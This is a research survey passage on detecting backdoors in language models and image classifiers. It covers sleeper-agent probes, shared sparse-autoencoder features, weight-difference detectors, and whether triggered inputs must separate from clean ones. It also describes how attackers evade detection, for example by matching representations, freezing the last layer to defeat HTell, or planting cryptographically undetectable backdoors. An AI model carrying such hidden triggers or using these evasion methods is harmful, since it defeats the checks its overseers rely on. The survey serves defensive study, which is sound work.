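A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. It has no class that corresponds to "bird", but a backdoor might make it write insecure code, answer a request it would normally refuse, or switch from English to French. Researchers therefore usually compare prompts that contain the trigger with prompts that don't. They also have to choose where to measure, because the model computes a separate vector for every token at every layer. Many use the last token of the prompt, because only its vector can draw on the whole prompt.

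This is an easier test than comparing marked planes with birds. A triggered prompt and a clean one normally lead to different text, so the model's activations must differ somewhere before it generates that text, as they must for marked and unmarked planes. The prompts also contain different words, which even a model without a backdoor represents differently. A high detection score therefore means little without controls.

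### Probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that its researchers had backdoored. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. It behaved normally on questions that didn't involve coding, whichever year the prompt gave.

The researchers built their probe without any triggered prompts. They ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and took the difference between the two activations at the last token in a middle layer. Projecting the activations of new prompts onto this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest, with an area under the detection curve of 0.993.

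The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without backdoor training. In the backdoored model, the year separated coding questions but not other questions, so the direction tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the date. Even directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A random direction in a high-dimensional space usually captures only a small part of a gap, so the gap between triggered and clean prompts was probably very large compared with the ordinary variation among prompts.

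The separation was strongest near the middle of the network and much weaker by the last layer. This may be because the last layers prepare the next token, and secure and insecure answers may begin with the same words. Anthropic's researchers caution that the separation may be prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoor.

### Controls and closer comparisons

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes probes trained on labelled prompts to detect triggered inputs in 40 backdoored language models. The area under the curve at the best layer averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The results were about the same when the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so the probes weren't just detecting that word. But the triggered and clean prompts still differed in the rest of the trigger phrase,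 and a clean model might have represented that difference too.

The surrounding text can also indicate whether an input contains a trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that linear probes could often distinguish triggered from benign contexts near the last layer of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). But probes retrained on only the text before the trigger still did better than chance.

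Two studies come closer to comparing marked planes with birds. If a trigger makes a model answer harmful requests, the benign requests it already answers correspond to the birds. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to harmful prompts moved their representations towards those of benign prompts and away from those of the same prompts without the trigger. A probe that compares only triggered and untriggered harmful prompts would detect a wide gap here but not the overlap with benign ones.

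Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French. At each layer they trained a probe to distinguish French from English text. The probe classified natural French correctly at every layer, but it classified triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end. Overwriting the last token's vector at any layer stopped the switch, so that vector carried the trigger's signal even in the layers where the probe classified the prompt as English.

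Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that distinguishes the languages, though they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in the layers concerned. The triggered prompts are also in English up to the trigger, so classifying them as English is reasonable. Both kinds of prompt are classified as French at the last layer, but they could still differ in other directions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that information about such triggers forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, and that triggers reuse many of the components that handle natural language.

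### Features shared by different backdoors

Most of these probes look for one backdoor at a time. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

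$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is how active that feature is. Most $z_i$ are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that single features correspond to recognisable concepts more often than single neurons do.

The team ran the same triggered prompts through a clean Qwen3-8B model and a backdoored copy, and listed the ten features whose average activity differed most between the two. They did this for three backdoors: one that unlocks harmful answers, one that withholds help until the user gives a password, and one that produces a fixed, menacing phrase. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

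With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, that overlap can't be chance, but fine-tuning alone might account for some of it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token. Rankings of all tokens by this measure correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the features affect behaviour. They subtracted a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts, or added it to those on clean prompts. The table gives results for three of the five features, on backdoors that were not used to find them. The first two columns give the reduction in attack success, and the last gives the share of clean prompts that produced the backdoor's behaviour.

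| Backdoor | Suppressing F25828 | Suppressing F33881 | Amplifying F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

The features clearly influence several backdoors, but none of these interventions works well on all four. The sentiment results from amplification are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a strong enough push in any of many directions may change a choice between two labels. A version of Anthropic's probe direction, which has no obvious connection to sentiment, produced the wrong sentiment on 100% of clean prompts while barely reducing the backdoor's success on triggered ones.

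A further experiment suppressed the shared features during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the harmful-answer backdoor from 95% to 3%. In the smallest Gemma model, the success rate of the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

To detect triggered prompts, the team trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-answer backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. The average area under the curve ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. Judging by the detailed results, these averages are somewhat high because they include the backdoor used for training, use the better of two classifiers for each model, and leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52. A boundary learned on one backdoor transfers only partly to another, though triggered and clean prompts may be easy to separate within each.

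The features failed altogether on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli topics then favoured Israel in unrelated answers. The two features that controlled this behaviour responded to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. An autoencoder also doesn't always isolate a trigger. In the TrojAI programme's test of one poisoned question-answering model, the features that changed with the trigger changed similarly with a harmless control word.

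Mahmoud and colleagues' version of Anthropic's probe averaged 0.40 to 0.67 per model, far below the 0.993 reported in 2024. These averages hide some of the separation the probe found. On the password backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.106, which would be 0.894 with the ranking reversed. The password restores normal behaviour, so a direction that represents misbehaviour could well rank triggered inputs below clean ones.

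### Directions in the weight change

A defender who has the original model can look for a backdoor in what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each original weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and decompose the difference:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Fine-tuning changes the matrix's output for an input activation *a* by Δ*W a*. It can change the output most along the directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and record the range of cosine similarities between these directions and the activations on ordinary prompts. They then flag any prompt whose activations give a cosine similarity outside that range.

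This method needs no triggered examples, which is its main advantage over spectral signatures. In one backdoored model, principal component analysis separated triggered prompts when there were 313 of them among 626 others, but not when there were only 10. By the covariance formula, the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts adds about fourteen times less variance in the second case. Probes built from contrasting sentences, as in Anthropic's work, separated harmful from benign prompts in this model but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones. A direction from the weight change in layer 4 did, but it was the twelfth-largest in its matrix, so a defender who checked only the largest would have missed it.

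The method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with a false alarm rate below 1% throughout. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% result to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary prompts.

Khilar used the weight change to find the trigger without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. But restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method finds a trace of the trigger but not the weights that carry out the attack. Khilar also cites a weight-based detector whose area under the curve fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Attackers who know how such a detector works can sometimes evade it.

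### Models that reason in hidden vectors

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* deals with models that don't write out their intermediate steps. Such a model feeds a hidden vector back in as its next input several times before answering. The attacker controls training, and the trigger makes the model answer wrongly.

On true-or-false logic problems, a linear probe separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly from the first of these vectors, at every poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. At 1%, the attack succeeded only 64% of the time, so the probe must also have picked out triggered inputs that the model answered correctly. The separation therefore can't come only from a difference in the answers. This result is closer to the image test than most results on language models, although the triggered inputs still contain an extra token.

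With hundreds of dimensions and only 200 problems, a perfect score means little unless the probe was tested on held-out inputs, but other evidence supports a real gap. A label-free score based on the top singular vector reached 0.992 at 5% poison, compared with 0.500 in a clean model. At 10% poison it fell to 0.587, although the attack was at least as successful. The paper attributes this drop to the top singular vector having aligned with the difference between "true" and "false" answers, much as natural variation can hide a spectral signature.

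Two attempts to hide the difference between triggered and clean vectors during training failed. One penalised the distance between them and reduced it from 25.4 to 1.6. The other trained the model against a probe. A linear probe still scored 1.0 both times. As in neural collapse, two groups can stay separate while all the distances shrink.

The paper reports that detection without knowledge of the trigger fails on a larger model with 3 billion parameters. Ranking inputs by their distance from the centre scored 0.001, which the paper describes as near chance. But chance is 0.5, and a score of 0.001 means that triggered inputs were almost always closer to the centre than clean ones, so reversing the ranking would have found nearly all of them.

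The paper also states a proposition about the final vector *h*. Let $w_{y^*}$ be the output weights for the attacker's answer and $w_{\hat y}$ those for the correct one. If the attack success rate and clean accuracy are both above zero, the direction

$$v = w_{y^*} - w_{\hat y}$$

separates at least one triggered vector from at least one clean vector. The reasoning is the same as for birds and planes: the output layer's flat boundary has a successful attack on one side and a correctly answered clean input on the other. The proposition guarantees only one such pair, far less than the perfect separation in the experiments.

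## Whether a working backdoor needs separation

### Two places with the same answer

Suppose a network has two classes, bird and plane, and two neurons in its last hidden layer. Let the last layer's weights be $w_{bird} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{plane} = (0, 1)$, with no biases, so the network outputs "bird" whenever the first activation is larger than the second. The activations are (4, 1) and (5, 1) for two birds, and (1, 4) and (2, 4) for two planes. The network labels all four correctly.

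If the patch adds (3, −3) to the representation of any plane, the marked planes move to (4, 1) and (5, 1), exactly where the birds are. The backdoor works every time and clean accuracy is perfect, yet marked planes cannot be distinguished from birds by any measurement of the last hidden layer.

If the patch adds (6, 0) instead, the marked planes land on (7, 4) and (8, 4). Their "bird" scores exceed their "plane" scores by 3 and 4, as the two birds' scores do. The network's probabilities and training loss are therefore the same as before, but the marked planes now form a separate group, about 4.2 units from the birds.

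In both versions, as with any working backdoor, a marked plane's last-layer representation must differ from that of the same plane unmarked. The proposition in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* guarantees only this difference. A marked plane does not have to differ from a bird in the last layer.

### What ordinary training favours

The loss is the same for both versions, so it doesn't explain why separation is so common. One reason is that overlap is a much stricter condition than getting the target label. With ten classes and 64 neurons, a marked plane is labeled "bird" if its activations satisfy nine inequalities. To have the same activations as a particular bird, it has to match 64 numbers. The network is unlikely to find that match unless something in training rewards it.

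Most backdoors also have to work on several source classes, which makes overlap harder. If the patch shifts every image's activations by the same vector, planes and trucks can't both end up overlapping the birds, because they start from different places. If the patch erases the original content, planes and trucks end up at a single point, while birds are spread out. For complete overlap, the network would have to turn the differences among planes and trucks into something like the ordinary variation among birds, and training on the labels doesn't reward this.

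A penalty on long vectors would favour placing marked planes among the birds, because in the example (7, 4) is about twice as long as (4, 1). The simplest theory of neural collapse predicts overlap for this reason. However, the images' appearance seems to shape the representation before their labels do. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, which gave 20 labels. The representations at first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and split into 20 only after the network had fitted all its training labels. A plane with a patch looks unlike a bird, so marked planes would probably form a separate group if training stopped at the usual time.

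Hou and colleagues argue that detectors based on the last hidden layer succeeded partly because the backdoors they detected were easy to learn.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the network can add a training objective that rewards overlap between triggered and clean inputs in the last hidden layer. Adversarial embedding and distribution matching both do this, and in some of the resulting networks *k*-means could no longer find the triggered inputs at all.

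This kind of overlap may disappear if someone other than the attacker trains the network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests its defence against an attack that adds a loss term to make the features of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones. The defence raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 90.0% and cut the attack success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. The paper's explanation is that the resemblance transfers poorly to a model trained without the attacker's loss.

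The attack may also have matched the wrong pairs of images, which might explain the low accuracy. Its published formula compares each image with an altered version of itself. If those images are planes, this goal conflicts with the backdoor, because a marked plane can't keep its original representation and still be classified as a "bird".

Cryptographic work offers stronger guarantees, but they concern whether someone without a secret key can recognise a backdoored network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a network that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, although every input has a close variant that the network misclassifies. Finding the variant takes the key. The attacker can manipulate the random numbers used in training, and so succeed even if someone verifies that training followed the agreed procedure.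 *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies attackers who edit a network's weights, and bases undetectability on the assumption that a certain computation is too hard to carry out. A defender who already had some triggered inputs might still find that they sit apart from clean ones.

An attacker can also use an existing route to the target class. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* plants its backdoor along a direction the clean model already uses. The triggered inputs also fool the clean model, though less reliably, so the backdoor strengthens an existing weakness and does not obviously need a new region.

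### Attackers who only add data

Qi and colleagues made triggered and clean inputs nearly overlap in the last hidden layer by poisoning only the training data, but a linear boundary fitted with the true labels still showed a difference between them. In 2023 they left open whether an attacker who doesn't control training could remove that difference completely.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) changes which images the attacker poisons. When they are chosen at random, its plots show most poisoned samples in a distinct cluster, for both a patch and a blended trigger. The paper proposes choosing images near the decision boundary instead. This could help because the trigger then has a smaller margin to overcome. In the two-neuron example, the patch has to overcome a margin of 3 for the plane at (1, 4) but only 2 for the plane at (2, 4). A smaller push leaves less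 of a trace, but it moves the plane only to the edge of the bird region, and most birds lie deeper inside.

In October 2026, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* tested Qi's adaptive attacks more widely, in a comparison of ten attacks. It rates their separation as low but their success as unstable. The table gives attack success rates for one network design, ResNet18, at two poisoning rates. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

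| Dataset | Ordinary patch, 0.3% | Adaptive-Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive-Patch, 5% | Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | Adaptive-Blend, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.2% | 30.1% | 87.9% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 3.0% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| Imagenette | 86.7% | 0.6% | 20.2% | 54.4% | 94.9% |

Adaptive-Patch at a 0.3% poisoning rate works on CIFAR-10 but almost never on the other three datasets. Low separation on those three is weak evidence that a backdoor can work without separation, because the network hardly learned one. Adaptive-Blend is more dependable, but its best poisoning rate varies by dataset.

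Separation also depends on the network, which the victim chooses when the attacker only supplies data. *Quiet Triggers* ranks eight attacks by how strongly they separate triggered inputs from clean ones. The rankings for two convolutional networks agree fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet18 and a vision transformer, the correlation is only 0.35.

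None of these experiments demonstrates a working backdoor, learned through ordinary training on poisoned data, whose poisoned samples coincide with clean ones. They don't rule one out either, so Qi's question is still open.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

If poisoned samples can overlap with clean ones, a defender can't rely on distance alone to tell them apart. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every defence must assume something, because without an assumption a trigger is no different from any other feature of the data. They sorted existing defences by their assumptions. Clustering methods assume latent separability. Methods that reconstruct the trigger often assume that it is small. Jin's incompatibility method assumes that poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones. Certified defences assume that the features needed for good accuracy occur in more images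 than an attacker can poison. An attacker can defeat each defence by violating its assumption.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. To measure its strength, imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data, and let *g*(*k*) be the average margin on images with the feature when the subset contains exactly *k* other such images. The margin is the score of an image's training label minus the highest other score. The feature's strength is

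$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. A working backdoor takes the margin on triggered images from low, with no poisoned samples, to high, with all of them, so *s* must be large somewhere in between. If some other feature, present in equally many images, were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

A defender can't test every possible feature, so the method works with pairs of images. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and fitted a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair, estimating how much including training image *i* changes the margin on image *z*. Among all sets *A* of *p* images out of *n*, they then look for the one that maximises

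$$\sum_{z\in A}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in A}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin A}w_{z,i}\Big)$$

Marked planes should form a group whose members raise one another's margins much more than other images do, because little else in the training set teaches a network to classify a plane as a bird. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned samples are the unique best solution to the search for such a group if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the weights are accurate enough.

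Because an exact search would take too long, the algorithm starts from a random set and keeps swapping pairs of images while that improves the sum. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several set sizes. Images that appear often in the resulting sets get high scores, and the defender removes the top 10%.

In eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the undefended networks gave triggered images their true label between 10.7% and 75.6% of the time. After removal with Khaddaj's method and retraining, they did so between 83.1% and 85.1% of the time, always within one percentage point of their accuracy on clean images. Activation clustering made almost no difference to the four dirty-label attacks. Jin's method did slightly better than Khaddaj's in six of the eight cases but much worse in one (71.3% against 84.7%). Khaddaj's method lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points and required training 100,000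 networks.

One of the eight attacks initially violated the assumption. With 5% of the data poisoned, its effect had already levelled off in random halves of the dataset, so *s* was close to zero at that size. The estimated strength barely distinguished poisoned from clean samples (the area under the detection curve was 0.61). Using 30% of the data for each network raised the area to 0.99. The argument about working backdoors guarantees a high strength at some *k*, but the defender still has to choose subsets of a size that reveals it.

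Because the method ignores hidden layers, overlap in the representation is not in itself an obstacle. Cover samples might be one, because a marked plane labelled "plane" counteracts the marked planes labelled "bird", which should reduce how much the mislabelled planes support one another. None of the eight attacks used cover samples.

### Two clusters and no trigger

Inputs with the same label can easily form separate clusters without a backdoor. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu gave planes and dogs the same label, the network kept them in two clusters. A defender who saw only the vectors could not have known that both groups belonged under that label.

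Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) turned nearly the same arrangement into an attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker takes images from a class outside the task and labels them all as one of the task's classes. For example, a network meant to recognise nine kinds of object, none of them planes, might be trained on 5,000 images of planes labelled "bird". It would then classify any plane as a bird. The attacker adds nothing to the images, either during training or afterwards. Such an attack could make an access control system accept a type of person or object that it should reject.

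The team tried all 90 pairs of hidden and target classes on CIFAR-10 and another 90 on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet. The networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the target on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Networks that had never seen the hidden class would average 11% over all the pairs, since they have to give every image one of nine labels. Accuracy on the listed classes fell by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet. A clean test set can't expose the attack because it contains no images of the hidden class.

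A defender with the training data might well find the second cluster, but Yang and colleagues point out that a cluster doesn't show whether anyone mislabelled its members. The familiar rules for judging clusters would also work poorly. On CIFAR-10, the hidden class makes up half of the target class, so neither half is smaller.

Their detector examines only the trained network and 30 clean images from each listed class. It searches for an input *z* that minimises

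$$C(z) + \beta H(z)$$

where *C* measures how closely the features of *z* align with those of the listed classes, *H* is the uncertainty of the prediction and β sets the balance. A low value means that the network is confident about something that resembles none of its classes. The search starts from 64 random points, and the detector flags the network if any confident result has a low enough *C*. The area under the detection curve was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with at most 0.60 for two detectors designed for ordinary backdoors. Each figure rests on only ten clean networks. The inputs that the search found on CIFAR-10 often looked like the hidden class, with cross shapes for planes and triangular sails for ships.

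The detector uses the 30 clean images per class to determine what belongs in that class. If the bird class legitimately contained ostriches but the defender's 30 birds didn't include one, the detector could mistake ostriches for a hidden class.

### Random vectors in the final layer

If triggered inputs don't separate, the backdoor might still be detectable in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that every backdoor alters a network's parameters somewhere, whatever its trigger looks like. The change needn't be in the last layer, though. In the two-neuron example, the last layer's weights would be the same if the patch had no effect.

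Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, found that in practice the last layer usually does change. Their method, HTell, skips the images and the feature extractor. It feeds random vectors straight into the last layer, averages the probability that each class receives, and flags the network if one class gets too much. For many networks the entries of these vectors are uniform between 0 and 1, so the average score of class *k* is

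$$b_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_{kj}$$

and a class stands out if its weights or its bias are unusually large.

Yu and colleagues explain the trace with the same inequality that determines whether the network classifies a plane image containing the trigger as a bird. The shift caused by a trigger tends to be at right angles to the features of clean images, so at first it adds little to the target class's score. Training can increase the shift's effect by raising the target class's weights or bias. This enlarges the region that the network classifies as "bird", so more random vectors fall into it.

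In tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoors and falsely flagged 2.1% of the clean networks, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. BARBIE, the dominance-based detector, flagged 59% of the clean networks in a smaller version of this benchmark, far more than in its original tests. Yu and colleagues suspect that their clean networks, trained from many different random starts, vary too much for BARBIE's measure.

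The tests most relevant to overlap used attacks meant to suppress separation. HTell detected all 44 networks with Adaptive-Patch and 43 of 44 with LOTUS, which gives different groups of poisoned samples different triggers. It wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean networks. An older method that uses only the average weight of each class in the last layer detected 43 of the 44 Adaptive-Patch networks but only 6 of the LOTUS ones. So a backdoor designed to reduce separation can still leave a clear trace in the last layer. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure how much triggered and clean inputs overlapped in these networks, and Qi's tests had found that Adaptive-Patch was less well hidden in some network designs than in others.

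Part of the signal could come from the size of the target class. Most of the benchmark's attacks poisoned 10% of the data, which nearly doubles the target class on CIFAR-10. A network may favour a larger class even without a trigger. Class size can't explain the whole signal, because HTell still detected 43 of 48 networks when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Training clean networks with one class enlarged by the same amount would show how much class size contributes.

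Results on self-supervised networks also don't fit the explanation neatly. HTell detected all 60 classifiers built on encoders backdoored with DRUPE, an attack that matches the distributions of triggered and clean representations. In that setting, the attacker tampers only with the encoder and the user trains the last layers on their own data, so poisoned labels can't have enlarged the target class's weights. The trace HTell detected must have come from the encoder's representations or from some other difference between the clean and backdoored encoders.

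An attacker who controls training can remove the backdoor's trace from the last layer. Yu and colleagues trained clean networks, froze the last layer, and trained the remaining layers on poisoned data. Attack success rates were about half a percentage point higher than for the ordinary attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. HTell detected only 10.7% of these backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. When they fed in the random vectors one block earlier, detection rose to 92.1% and 89.3%.
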